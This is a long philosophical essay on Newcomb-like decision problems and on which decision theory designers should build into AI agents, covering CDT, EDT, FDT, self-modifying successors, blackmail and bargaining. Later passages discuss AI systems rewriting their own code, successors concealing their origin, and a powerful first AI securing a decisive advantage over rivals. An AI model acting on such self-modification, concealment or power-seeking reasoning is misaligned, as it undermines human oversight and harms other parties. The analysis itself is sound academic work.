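Two-boxers have their own taunt, which is that every one-boxer could have done better by $1,000. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whose case Neal discusses, tries to turn it against CDT. In his game, the clear box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing inside, the player must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

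| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Take two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |

If the predictor is right 80 percent of the time, a player who has already chosen expects to gain $5 by betting "right" and to lose $5 by betting "wrong". A CDT agent therefore bets "right", whichever boxes it took. But each plan that ends with that bet pays $50 less than some other plan, whatever the forecast was, so a CDT agent could have done better too. Ahmed accepts that EDT has the same problem, but he only wants to show that the taunt doesn't favour CDT. Neal replies that nobody could stage this game without fantastic technology, such as a simulation of the player's thoughts. He adds that CDT reaches a sensible plan if the predictor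 does use a simulation. The first part of his reply is weaker when the player is software, because software is easy to simulate.

*Two-boxing is irrational* gives another argument against two-boxing, based on the agent's aim. Suppose the agent has decided to take both boxes and now believes the opaque box is empty. Its aim can't be to get the most money, because it still accepts that it will probably get $1,000,000 if it takes one box. The only aim left is to get more than it *would* get by taking one box. The paper's central principle is that such an aim justifies an act only if that aim leads to a further one that can be stated without "would".

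A businessman, for instance, wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place. He thinks the rival would have made $1 million, so he aims to make more than that, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. The two-boxer's comparison gives it only the aim of getting more than nothing, which taking one box would serve just as well. A one-boxer can simply say that it aims to get $1 million.

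Lewis had already accepted that two-boxers rely on what would happen, so the dispute is about whether this principle is right. It seems to prove too much, because it would also count against chewing in Yudkowsky's gum case, unless the agent has already learned from its craving whether it has the gene. An agent that has decided to chew must also admit that it will probably live if it abstains, since abstaining is evidence that it lacks the gene. It can defend chewing only by saying that it would be worse off without the gum. Yet most people on both sides of Newcomb's problem think the agent should chew.

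### Two copies of one program

The reply that the predictor rewards irrationality doesn't work when there is no predictor. In one version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, a deterministic AI system plays against an exact copy of itself light-years away. The two run in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard, and each wants money only for itself. Each can either cooperate by sending the other $1,000,000 or defect by keeping $1,000. CDT recommends keeping the $1,000, as before.

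But the two systems always write the same thing on their whiteboards. Even if someone offered the first system $10 million to make the boards differ, it could not do so. For the same reason, it cannot keep the $1,000 while its copy sends the million.

Suppose the system starts out 99 percent sure that its copy will keep the money. CDT then values sending at $10,000 and keeping at $11,000. But the system knows that if it sends the million, it will receive a million, barring a hardware fault, so it has no reason to expect the $10,000 that CDT uses to make the choice. This argument applies equally before and after the copying, so it is about the act itself and not only about what sort of agent it is best to be.

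A causal theorist can reply that the $10,000 measures what sending would cause, given what the agent now believes about a copy it can't influence, and was never a forecast. This is consistent, but it requires the agent to give weight to an outcome it knows is impossible. The reply would be easier to accept if the copies were only approximate, because then the mixed outcomes could happen.

### A predictor that could exist

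Neal thinks philosophers have failed to agree because they rarely say how the predictor works. In his own version, the predictor uses ordinary statistics. She sorts players into categories and uses data from earlier players to estimate how many people in each category take one box. She might record whether people were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres, which gives 16 categories. To collect honest data, she would have to convince the earlier players that she could already predict them. Neal grants that this would be difficult, expensive and unethical, but it wouldn't take any new technology.

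In one of his examples, 80 percent of players belong to a category in which 5 percent take one box, and the rest to a category in which 55 percent do. If the predictor goes by the majority in each category, she correctly predicts 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. She can equalize these rates at about 77 percent by predicting one-boxing for a random 14 percent of the first category. That is well above the 50.05 percent accuracy required for EDT to recommend taking one box.

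The players mustn't know too much about how the predictor makes her predictions, however. If she asks a philosophy student only what she studies, and the student knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, the student can infer before choosing that her box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what the box contains, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes. Neal's predictor can avoid this by keeping the categories secret.

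Neal's argument for taking both boxes starts from a medical case much like the gum case. A lesion causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. Neal then changes the case so that everybody wants to smoke, but people with the lesion are more likely to adopt a decision rule that favours smoking. The agent can no longer tell from a craving whether she is likely to have the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks she should still smoke, because abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion.

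Neal sees the same structure in his version of Newcomb's problem, which takes place in a town that Norwegians and Italians settled. The two groups differ in religion, diet, reading and family ties. A predictor who is right 80 percent of the time might be using church membership, library loans or bowling scores. A player can't tell which influences shaped both her own reasoning and the choices in the predictor's data. But taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under every possible explanation, so he concludes that she doesn't need to know which one is true.

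Ahmed rejects that last step. The player's choice is evidence about what is in the box only until she learns the explanation, so he sees nothing wrong with her choosing differently before and after. Neal replies that in the smoking lesion case, an EDT agent would pay to learn whether it had the lesion and then smoke whatever the answer was, which he finds clearly irrational. In Schwarz's exercise, by contrast, an EDT agent pays to avoid information.

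Neal also suggests why people might take one box by mistake. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice, and 65 percent took one box. They also found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know the other player's move but defect when they do, whichever move it is. Uncertainty may therefore encourage people to act as if they could influence what they can't. The Newcomb experiment is weak evidence about careful reasoning, though, since the stakes were around a dollar and the program didn't exist.

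Neal argues against EDT, and his argument may not apply to FDT. A predictor who relies on bowling scores isn't computing the output of the agent's decision function, just as a gene isn't. An FDT agent would then model the forecast as not depending on its decision, and would take both boxes. It might model the forecast as depending on its decision if it thought the people in the predictor's data reasoned as it does, but FDT has no settled rule for how similar they would have to be.

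### A predictor that runs the chooser

Neal argues that a predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail to be right about them 99.99 percent of the time. He assumes that consciousness depends on how a system functions, not on what it is made of. The simulation would then be conscious, and its thoughts would be just like the real player's. Someone deciding which boxes to take therefore couldn't tell whether she was the real player or the simulation.

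This changes what CDT recommends. If she is the real player, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. With equal chances of being either, the advantage of one-boxing is:

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the calculation. The same calculation favors taking one box even if the agent has only about a one in a thousand chance of being the simulation.

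The argument works only if the simulation cares whether the real player gets the money. If it cares only about itself, and expects the predictor to switch it off whatever it chooses, CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in a being who can't tell whether she is the real player. The argument also fails if the player can be sure that she is conscious and that a simulation wouldn't be, because she then knows she is real.

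A CDT agent that can't tell which of the two copied programs it is will still keep the $1,000. Each program wants money only for itself, and it loses $1,000 by sending the million, whichever of the two it is.

Neal leaves artificial players aside. He accepts that a predictor could forecast a digital agent's choice perfectly by running a copy first. But he isn't sure that the right decision for an AI is the same as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

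A designer can choose her agent's goal, which is fixed in a human player. Suppose her program's goal is to raise the balance of a particular bank account. A copy running in a predictor's test has the same goal, so a CDT program that assigns enough probability to being the copy will take one box. A program that values only the reward its own run receives has no such reason to take one box. There is also no copy if the predictor proves what the program will do by analysing its code without running it. A CDT agent therefore does not always take both boxes, and the designer has to know how it will be tested before she can say what it will do.

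### Rational acts and good designs

The dilemma runs together three questions:

- Which act is rational for an agent that is already facing the boxes?
- Which disposition is it best for an agent to have?
- Which agent is it best for a designer to build?

A causal theorist can answer "take both boxes" to the first question and "one-boxing" to the other two without contradiction, because CDT assesses the act and the disposition separately, each by its effects. Taking both boxes gives the agent $1,000 more, while having a one-boxing disposition when the predictor looks causes the predictor to fill the box.

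Moral philosophers make a similar distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, and also that people produce more welfare if they keep their promises without calculating. Her theory then implies that people should not apply it directly. Many philosophers find this awkward, but few think it shows that utilitarianism is false.

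Other philosophers tie rationality to success. David Gauthier argued in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly present FDT as an account of rational action and support it by showing that FDT agents end up with more utility than their rivals. If success is the right test, the best way of deciding is also the rational one, and a designer should build an agent that uses it.

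Supporters of this approach add that moving a decision process from a brain to a chip doesn't change whether it is correct, just as arithmetic has the same rules for people and calculators. This is a fair point, but the causal theorist's distinction depends on timing. The designer acts before the prediction and the agent acts after it, which would also be true if the designer were training a human.

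Buck Shlegeris reports that his colleague, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, thinks the two camps mostly disagree about which question decision theory should answer, and that updateless theories are plainly more suitable than CDT or EDT for building AI. Some people who favour CDT as an account of rational choice also say they wouldn't build AI systems that always act on it. This difference in questions explains much of the dispute, but not all of it, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that two-boxing is the wrong act, and the case of the copied programs is also an argument about the act.

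### The designer's calculation

Suppose a designer follows CDT and will receive whatever her agent wins. A predictor will examine the finished agent and forecast its choice with 99 percent accuracy. The designer can expect $990,000 if she builds a one-boxer and $11,000 if she builds a two-boxer. EDT gives the same sums for the player in Newcomb's problem, but here CDT gives them too, because the design affects what the predictor finds. The designer should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 more for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer. She may later think her agent is choosing irrationally when it leaves the $1,000 behind, but she would still have been wrong to build a two-boxer.

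The same reasoning applies when both boxes are transparent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent that leaves the $1,000 does far better on average than one that takes it. If the predictor has not yet read the agent, a designer who follows CDT should build the one that leaves the $1,000, even though CDT implies that the agent itself should take it.

Now suppose that the predictor never looks at the agent. Last year she studied the designer, forecast which kind of agent the designer would build, and filled the box only if she expected a one-boxer. The design can no longer change what is in the box, so a two-boxer will win $1,000 more than a one-boxer whatever the forecast was, and CDT recommends building the two-boxer. The designer is in the same position as the player in the original problem, so anyone who finds two-boxing compelling there should find it compelling here. A designer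 who follows EDT would build a one-boxer. A designer who follows FDT would do the same if the predictor made her forecast by modelling the designer's decision.

A real designer may not know whether the predictor will read the finished agent or has already fixed its forecast. Building a one-boxer rather than a two-boxer gains $979,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second. So a causal designer should build the one-boxer if the chance that the predictor will read the agent is more than about one in a thousand. The threshold depends on the prizes, but it stays low whenever the hidden prize is much larger than the visible one.

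Much the same reasoning applies if the designer releases two copies of one program into the twin prisoner's dilemma, because her design determines both moves. Two cooperators would get $1,000,000 each and two defectors $1,000 each, so under CDT she should build cooperators. But if another company has already built the opponent, her design can't change how it plays, so under CDT she should build a defector, even if the other company's engineers think exactly as she does.

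A statistical predictor like Neal's falls in between. Suppose she judges a new agent by how the same developer's earlier models behaved. The new agent's design has no effect on this forecast, so that favours building a two-boxer. But the agent's behaviour will become part of the data she uses to judge the developer's later models. Giving up $1,000 now is worthwhile if it raises even one later model's chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

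The first conditional therefore needs a further premise, that the agent's design won't influence what others predict about it. Developers can seldom assume this, since other people can test, copy and study a system after its release. Lukeprog and crazy88's original wording is easier to defend because it is about developing a theory. If two-boxing is compelling, philosophers have reason to look for a theory of rational choice that recommends it. Building that theory into a machine is a separate decision, and CDT itself will often recommend against it.

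This isn't a causal argument for FDT. A causal designer wants her agent to take one box when the predictor examines the agent, because her design then helps cause the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor made its forecast before she designed the agent, she would want it to take both. An FDT agent would still take one box in that case if the predictor had worked out what its decision function would return.

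## What successor would a causal agent build?

A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code is in much the same position as a designer who follows CDT. If it expects somebody to study its code later and predict its choices, then under CDT it should replace itself with an agent that takes one box. So perhaps designers needn't choose between the theories, because they could build a CDT agent and let it replace itself with something better. Decision theorists call the agent it would build, or turn itself into, Son-of-CDT. They disagree about what this successor would be like, and about whether other agents could exploit it because it came from a CDT agent.

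### Rules that preserve themselves

A decision rule is reflectively stable if its followers, given the chance, would only build successors that use the same rule. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to write, gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough. A satisficer would be willing to build another satisficer, but it might be just as willing to build an agent that maximizes expected utility, since that would also do well enough. Satisficing therefore isn't reflectively stable.

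A stable rule can still be a bad one. An agent that cares only about making paperclips will only build agents that care about paperclips. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the sillier example of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent following this rule would keep it, because "alphabetical decision theory" comes before both "causal decision theory" and "logical decision theory" (LDT), the family name for TDT, FDT and UDT.

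An agent can also keep its goals while changing how it makes decisions. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any intelligent system will tend to protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of each modification and judges the future by its current goals. A CDT agent that meets both conditions will keep its goals, but it may still want to stop using CDT.

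### Why a causal agent would rewrite itself

In an example from Arbital, a CDT agent learns at 7 a.m. that a Newcomb predictor will examine it at 7:30 and that it will face the boxes at 8. The agent might pay an assistant $100, or even $100,000, to stand beside the boxes and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. The threat is worth the money because it will change what the predictor finds at 7:30. But if the agent unexpectedly gets the chance at 8 to pay another $100 to send the assistant away, it will do so, because the prediction is already over and paying $100 frees it to pick up $1,000.

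Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. The agent wants money at both times, but at 7 it wants to take one box at 8, and when 8 comes it wants to take both.

Software has no need of an armed assistant, because it can change its own code. Soares and Fallenstein work through a case with four steps, using the prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each:

1. A CDT agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
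2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The copies play the prisoner's dilemma against each other.

At step 1, rewriting itself to cooperate causes both copies to cooperate, so the agent expects 2 instead of 1 and makes the change. If it doesn't change then, it won't at step 3 either, because it now has a copy whose choice it can't influence, and becoming a cooperator would leave it with 1 less whatever the copy does. The copy reasons in the same way, so both defect.

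The agent's preferences are the same at both steps, so preferences alone don't determine what it will try to bring about. That also depends on how it works out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent always does this from the present moment, treating everything it can no longer influence as fixed. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of working this out an "optimization target". A CDT agent's target changes as time passes, and at any moment the agent would like to prevent further change.

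Causal theorists needn't find this embarrassing, since they already separate the best act from the best disposition. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Arbital quotes, imagines a two-boxer named Rachel who wishes she were the one-boxing type but still thinks she should take both boxes. Arbital replies that in computer science, it seems like a serious fault if a program's later output works against its earlier output. It compares the causal agent to a person who pays $1 to throw a switch and another $1 to throw it back.

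A CDT agent that is free to rewrite itself and expects to face predictors won't remain a CDT agent for long, so its designer has to judge the agent that replaces it. She can't predict the machine's later behavior by separating acts from dispositions.

### A successor with a date in it

The usual description of that agent comes from asking which program a CDT agent would prefer to become at a particular moment. Suppose it gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and will face Newcomb's problem at 9. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and it may have scanned the agent at 6, before the rewrite, or it may scan it at 8. Let p be the probability, as the agent sees it at 7, that the scan at 6 led to a full box. By causal reckoning, the possible rewrites are worth:

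| | Predictor scanned at 6 a.m. | Predictor will scan at 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Become an agent that takes one box | p × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Become an agent that takes both | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |

The rewrite can influence a scan at 8 but not a scan at 6. So the agent turns itself into a program that takes one box if the scan came after 7 and both boxes if it came before. By the same reasoning, it will cooperate with a copy made after 7 and defect against one made earlier.

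The predictor has no corresponding reason to treat the two scans differently. If it is good enough, it can work out from the 6 a.m. scan that the agent will rewrite itself and that the new program will take both boxes at 9, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The copy made at 6 will also rewrite itself into the same program at 7, and the two will defect against each other.

The agent doesn't need to know in advance which problems it will meet. It can build a successor that behaves like an LDT agent towards predictions and copies that the rewrite helps to cause, and like a CDT agent towards all others. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an agent that rewrites itself at time t will from then on do whatever would have been best by a causal calculation made at t. This ends the drift because the successor always calculates from 7 a.m., so it has no reason at 10 to want a different starting point.

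The clock time is shorthand for whether the rewrite can affect the other party's prediction or choice. Two predictors might both make their forecasts at 9:30, one by reading the new program and the other by working forward from a snapshot of the old one. Even if their forecasts were identical, the successor would take one box with the predictor that read the new program and both boxes with the one that used the snapshot. An agent too far away for news of the rewrite to reach it also counts as "before", however late it chooses.

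### Or whatever the world rewards

This derivation assumes that other agents care only about what the successor does. But a CDT agent will build whichever program has the best effects, and those can include other people's reactions to the code itself. It would build an alphabetical agent if somebody paid enough for one, and it would avoid any type of program that a powerful enemy hated. For this reason, Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who defends building CDT agents, expects that Son-of-CDT will generally have no simple description.

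The two accounts are compatible. In problems that are fair in the sense FDT's defenders use, a causal agent wants to build the dated successor. In other problems, the successor could be almost anything. Even in fair problems, the usual description specifies only the successor's behaviour, not its code. By CDT's accounting, a pure LDT program, with no date in it, loses $1,000 each time it faces a Newcomb prediction made before the dated successor's cutoff. If such cases are rare, and a pure program is easier to write or easier for others to trust, a CDT agent might prefer to build one.

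This makes the successor hard to examine in advance. Designers can study the rule they write, but the successor it leads to depends on who else is around and what those others will reward.

### Retro Blackmail

A self-modifying causal agent may also turn down a change that would clearly help it. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher who is known to be honest has the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this, and before he decides, it can rewrite itself so that it would refuse.

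If the virus is already out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. It would do much better if it were sure to refuse, since the researcher would then have no reason to release the virus. So one might expect it to rewrite itself given the chance.

It doesn't, because the researcher is making his forecast from the original code. He uses it to work out whether the system will rewrite itself, and the system's actual decision has no causal influence on that calculation. Let q be the probability, in the system's view, that he has concluded it will stay as it is and pay, in which case he releases the virus. The causal values are:

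Rewrite itself to refuse: q × (−$150 million)

Stay as it is and pay: q × (−$100 million)

By this reckoning, rewriting itself costs the system q × $50 million and gains it nothing. A researcher who forecasts well will foresee that the system will decide not to change, and will release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein add that if the system is certain of this (q = 1), it would pay $49 million to stop somebody else from installing the change. It would then pay the researcher $100 million, losing $149 million in total, even though he leaves alone systems that accept the change.

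An LDT agent treats its decision and the researcher's prediction of that decision as outputs of the same computation. If it rewrites itself, the researcher will have predicted this, so he does not release the virus and the agent loses nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein also show that making a causal agent updateless isn't enough. In an easier case, where the researcher obtains the code of an agent that has no chance to rewrite itself, an updateless causal agent refuses to pay and so avoids the blackmail. But it still compares policies by their causal effects. It pays in Retro Blackmail because the researcher's reasoning about the original code isn't one of those effects.

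The example works only under fairly special conditions. The researcher has to predict a long chain of reasoning from the old code and ignore the new code when he decides. If the system could show him its new code before he decided, rewriting itself would influence him, and CDT would recommend the rewrite. A causal designer could also write the refusal into the original program, since her choice affects the code he reads. But then she would have to foresee the threat herself, which she hoped to leave to the agent.

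### The case for building a causal agent anyway

Cohen argues that designers should build a CDT agent whether or not its code will attract predictors. An agent's code determines which acts it chooses, given everything it has done and observed so far. If the choice of code can affect the world only through those acts, then for any goal the designers know how to write down, they can't do better than an agent that picks the acts with the best consequences, which is a CDT agent.

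If the code can matter in other ways, for example because other agents read it, then the best code depends on details of the world that the designers may not know. But a capable CDT agent can investigate those details. If it finds that another program would make better use of its computer, energy and connections to the world, it will shut itself down and start that program instead. Cohen defines Son-of-CDT as the program that makes the best use of these resources, and says the way to get it is to run a CDT agent and wait.

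One argument for this is that designers who trust the agent to make important decisions should presumably trust its choice of successor too. If they don't trust the agent, they have a bigger problem than which decision theory it uses. Cohen also points out that nobody has fully defined an FDT agent.

He concedes that the agent might do badly in a Newcomb-like problem before it replaces itself, but he expects this period to be short. The meaning of "best" in his definition is a harder problem, because the agent ranks possible successors by their causal effects from the moment of the handover. In Retro Blackmail, this ranking puts the vulnerable program first, and an agent confident in the ranking will defend it at a cost of millions.

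The argument also assumes that the agent can redesign itself without damaging its goals. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the formal results on preserving goals through self-modification are conditional and concern idealized agents. It is still unclear how far such guarantees hold when a system based on a language model repeatedly revises the process by which it improves itself. Agents that use other decision theories can face this problem too, but a plan that depends on the agent replacing itself faces it immediately, while a designer who is satisfied with the original agent could try to prevent it from modifying itself.

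### The ultimatum game

In 2018, Cohen asked why anyone would expect a superintelligent causal agent to fail if it shared human goals. Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing.

In an ultimatum game over $10, a causal responder accepts a single cent, because once the offer is made, a cent is better than nothing. A causal proposer offers whatever it believes the responder insists on, as long as it can keep something. Yudkowsky imagines a logical decision theory (LDT) agent that predictably rejects anything under $9.99, so the causal agent offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. In Arbital's version, which uses whole dollars, the LDT agent similarly gets $9 in either role when both players know each other's code.

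Cohen replied that a CDT agent could anticipate this. If no rival existed yet, it would have time to replace itself with an agent that nobody could exploit. Yudkowsky disagreed. He expected the LDT agent to have simulated the CDT agent's choice of successor, and to hold out for $9.99 against whatever the CDT agent builds. The CDT agent predicts this but sees no way for its own choice to affect it. Against such a rival, a successor that insists on half gets nothing and one that gives in gets a cent, so the CDT agent builds one that gives in. This makes the rival's policy profitable. Yudkowsky thought every later generation would inherit the weakness. He made an exception for a restricted agent with a limited task, but thought CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects.

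This is Retro Blackmail with a bargainer in place of the blackmailer, and it too depends on the rival ignoring what the successor has become. Suppose the rival instead examines the successor and responds only to what the successor would do. If the successor refuses to give away more than $5, the rival gets nothing by holding out for $9.99 and $5 by accepting $5. The CDT agent's choice of successor would influence such a rival, so the agent would build a successor that refuses.

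Ignoring the successor's firmness is also risky for the rival. If the CDT agent builds a firm successor after all, perhaps because it misjudged the rival, both sides get nothing. LDT agents have this trouble with each other. As Arbital puts it, each would like to look like a rock with its demand written on it, and two such rocks get nothing. Nobody has derived a solution from first principles. One suggestion is that an agent that regards $5 as fair should accept a lower offer q only with probability

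(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The responder then accepts an offer of $4 about 83 percent of the time, so the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 it would get from a fair offer and gains nothing by being greedy. A causal responder can't follow this rule, because it never rejects money it is offered. Its successor could follow the rule with any proposer who reads the successor's code.

### Could anyone single out the causal agent's offspring?

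Cohen's main reply is that a rival can't define which agents count as a CDT agent's offspring. A CDT agent can bring other agents into existence in many ways, on any computer in the world. If the rival exploits every agent that came into being after some CDT agent existed, it exploits everyone, since there have already been human causal decision theorists. If it exploits only agents whose goals resemble those of an earlier CDT agent, it exploits every agent with human goals, whatever decision theory that agent follows. Perhaps it could exploit only agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, the agents that those made on purpose, and so on. Then an AI system would be a target if any of its programmers, or any of their ancestors, was a causal decision theorist. And if the rival's definition leaves out some kind of agent, a CDT agent will look for that omission and build an agent of that kind.

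Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would all tend to build, so a rival could recognize it as easily as it could recognize CDT. His answer doesn't fit well with the view that the successor depends on what the world rewards. If rivals treat some available type of agent fairly, a CDT agent will want to build that type.

Cohen's objection seems to me decisive against a rival with a general policy towards all descendants of causal agents, but weaker against one concerned with a single opponent. The researcher in Retro Blackmail has one program's original code and only needs to predict what it will become. A distant AI that expects to meet one civilization's system could do the same, if it could obtain or reconstruct that system's first version.

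Cohen also argues that such treatment is unfair in the technical sense. Defenders of FDT ask critics to set aside problems that punish an agent for the theory it uses, and exploiting agents because of who built them looks like such a problem. The successor could behave exactly like an agent with a different history and still get a worse deal. An LDT theorist can reply that the problem is fair to the parent, though unfair to the successor, because a fair payoff may depend on what an agent would do, including which successor it would build. The rival holds out because it has worked out that the CDT agent would build a successor that gives in. Cohen puts little weight on the fairness argument, because he doubts that designers should ignore unfair problems.

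Linda Linsefors later asked how the rival would know the successor's history. The successor could hide its origin, pose as an agent that had always followed LDT, or just leave the rival unsure, which would also help. Suppose the rival must demand either $9.99 or $5, and that descendants of CDT agents accept either demand while everyone else accepts only $5. Demanding $9.99 then pays better only if the rival is more than 50.05 percent sure that it is facing a descendant.

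How well a successor could hide depends on how much a rival can find out. Designers may publish their methods, and old code can survive in archives or stolen copies. Some people have imagined a superintelligence that reconstructs another system's source code by simulating the universe up to the moment of that system's creation. Others reply that random quantum events would interfere, and that the simulator still wouldn't know which part of the universe it was in. A CDT agent would at least be good at hiding, since concealment works by ordinary causes.

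Cohen's last reply is that a sufficiently powerful first AI would secure a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from building a rival that could challenge it. He adds that an AI that couldn't do this wouldn't meet his standard for success, whatever its decision theory. He admits that he would be conceding a good deal if his case rested on this point alone, because it makes CDT safe by removing everyone who might exploit it. The reply doesn't help a developer who expects several comparable systems to exist at once, and it doesn't cover an AI that another civilization built long ago and far away.

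Together, these replies make widespread exploitation of a causal agent's successors look unlikely. They don't rule out exploitation by a rival that knows the original program, can predict what successor it will lead to, and won't look at that successor.

### Agents beyond causal reach

Both sides accept that a causal agent and its successors would miss out on any gains from cooperating with agents they can't exchange signals with. If the universe is large enough, or is one of many, some of those agents may reason very much like ours. An LDT agent might cooperate with them. Suppose that two such civilizations can each give up 1 unit of what they value at home to create 3 units of what the other values. If both do it, each gains 2. For a CDT agent, giving is a loss of 1, because it can't influence what the other civilization does. For an LDT agent, giving is worthwhile if its decision to give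 raises the probability that the other civilization gives by more than 1/3.

Son-of-CDT doesn't recover this benefit. The rewrite didn't cause the resemblance between the two agents, and the other agent will never receive a message about the rewrite, so the successor treats the other agent's choice as given. Every agent descended from it does the same. Shortening the interim period wouldn't help, because the first CDT agent has this problem from the moment it is created.

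One of Cohen's critics considers this a potentially catastrophic loss, because he thinks most of the value we could create lies in places we can't causally reach. Cohen thinks we would lose nothing, because nothing we do makes those places better. He argues that changing one's decision procedure, like any other act, has only causal consequences, and that affecting a distant agent through a shared computation would require changing a mathematical fact, which is impossible.

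The critic agrees that nobody can change mathematics, but says he would cooperate anyway. He compares Cohen to a man who says that the future is already fixed and then walks off a cliff. He adds that the alternatives a causal theorist imagines never happen either. Cohen replies that our actions make a difference to the physical world but not to mathematics.

This is a very large twin prisoner's dilemma, and Cohen accepts the comparison. He would defect against his twin. He says he would rather be someone who cooperated, but only in the sense that he would rather be devout if someone would save the world in return. Anyone who thinks he should cooperate with his twin has some reason to worry about the distant agents too. That reason is much weaker, because a real civilization would have to guess what those agents value and how closely their reasoning resembles its own.

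The disagreement about value therefore follows from the disagreement about choice. It is hard to settle by compromise because the stakes are so unequal. A designer who gives the critic's view even a small chance of being right might think the large stakes make up for the low probability. Cohen thinks that spending even 0.1 percent of AI safety resources on the question would be too much, and that the first task is to build an AI that doesn't destroy the part of the world we can reach.

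## What do designers accept if they build a causal agent?

A designer who builds a causal decision theory (CDT) agent and prevents it from rewriting itself accepts that other parties can't rely on its promises once it has nothing more to gain from keeping them, and that someone who predicts it well can take money from it in trades it enters freely. In return, the designer can specify the agent with methods that scientists already use, and the agent has no reason to coordinate with copies of itself that it can't affect. The problems arise only when somebody can predict the agent, but some of them give other people a motive to try to predict it.

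### A promise the agent won't keep

In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers it a lift to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 for her when they arrive. She can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, being left to die costs the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

Once a CDT agent is safe in the city, paying costs $1,000 and brings it nothing, so it keeps the money. It can foresee this while it is still in the desert, so any promise it makes there is a lie. The driver almost always notices and leaves it behind. If she is also wrong about honest promises 1 percent of the time, the expected costs are:

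Agent that would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Agent that wouldn't pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Evidential decision theory (EDT) does no better, because an EDT agent in the city already knows it is safe. A functional decision theory (FDT) agent pays, so it usually gets the lift.

The problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people feel differently about the two cases because refusing to pay means betraying somebody who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions are poor evidence about rational choice. A causal theorist could instead conclude that people pay for moral reasons, which a purely selfish agent lacks.

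That reply suggests a remedy, since designers can choose what the agent wants. If breaking a promise is worse for a CDT agent than losing $1,000, the agent will pay, and its promise in the desert is honest. Deposits, contracts and a reputation with future drivers can have the same effect. Yudkowsky and Soares object that such arrangements take foresight and resources, and a dying hitchhiker can't arrange a deposit. A built-in preference for keeping promises avoids most of this problem, but it doesn't help if the driver forecasts what the agent will do without asking for a promise.

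### Choices that undermine themselves

A CDT agent at least knows what it will do in the hitchhiker problem, but it doesn't in Death in Damascus, a case Gibbard and Harper described. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for it tomorrow. The agent, which values its life at $1,000, can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death chose a city yesterday by predicting where the agent would go, and his predictions are never wrong. If they are in the same city tomorrow, the agent dies.

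If the agent expects to stay, it should expect Death in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but if it expects to flee, it should expect Death in Aleppo, so staying looks better. Each choice is evidence that the other would have been better, which decision theorists call decision instability. The standard Newcomb's problem is stable for a CDT agent, which prefers taking both boxes whatever it believes about the prediction.

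Some causal theorists add a test called ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it would still have the highest causal expected utility once the agent was sure of choosing it. Two-boxing passes this test, but in Death in Damascus neither staying nor fleeing does.

Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius have the agent treat its own leanings as evidence and keep deliberating until they settle. Suppose it starts out 90 percent sure that it will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so it leans more towards fleeing. That makes Death more likely to be in Aleppo, and the agent calculates again. If s is its probability of staying, deliberation ends where the two options are equally good:

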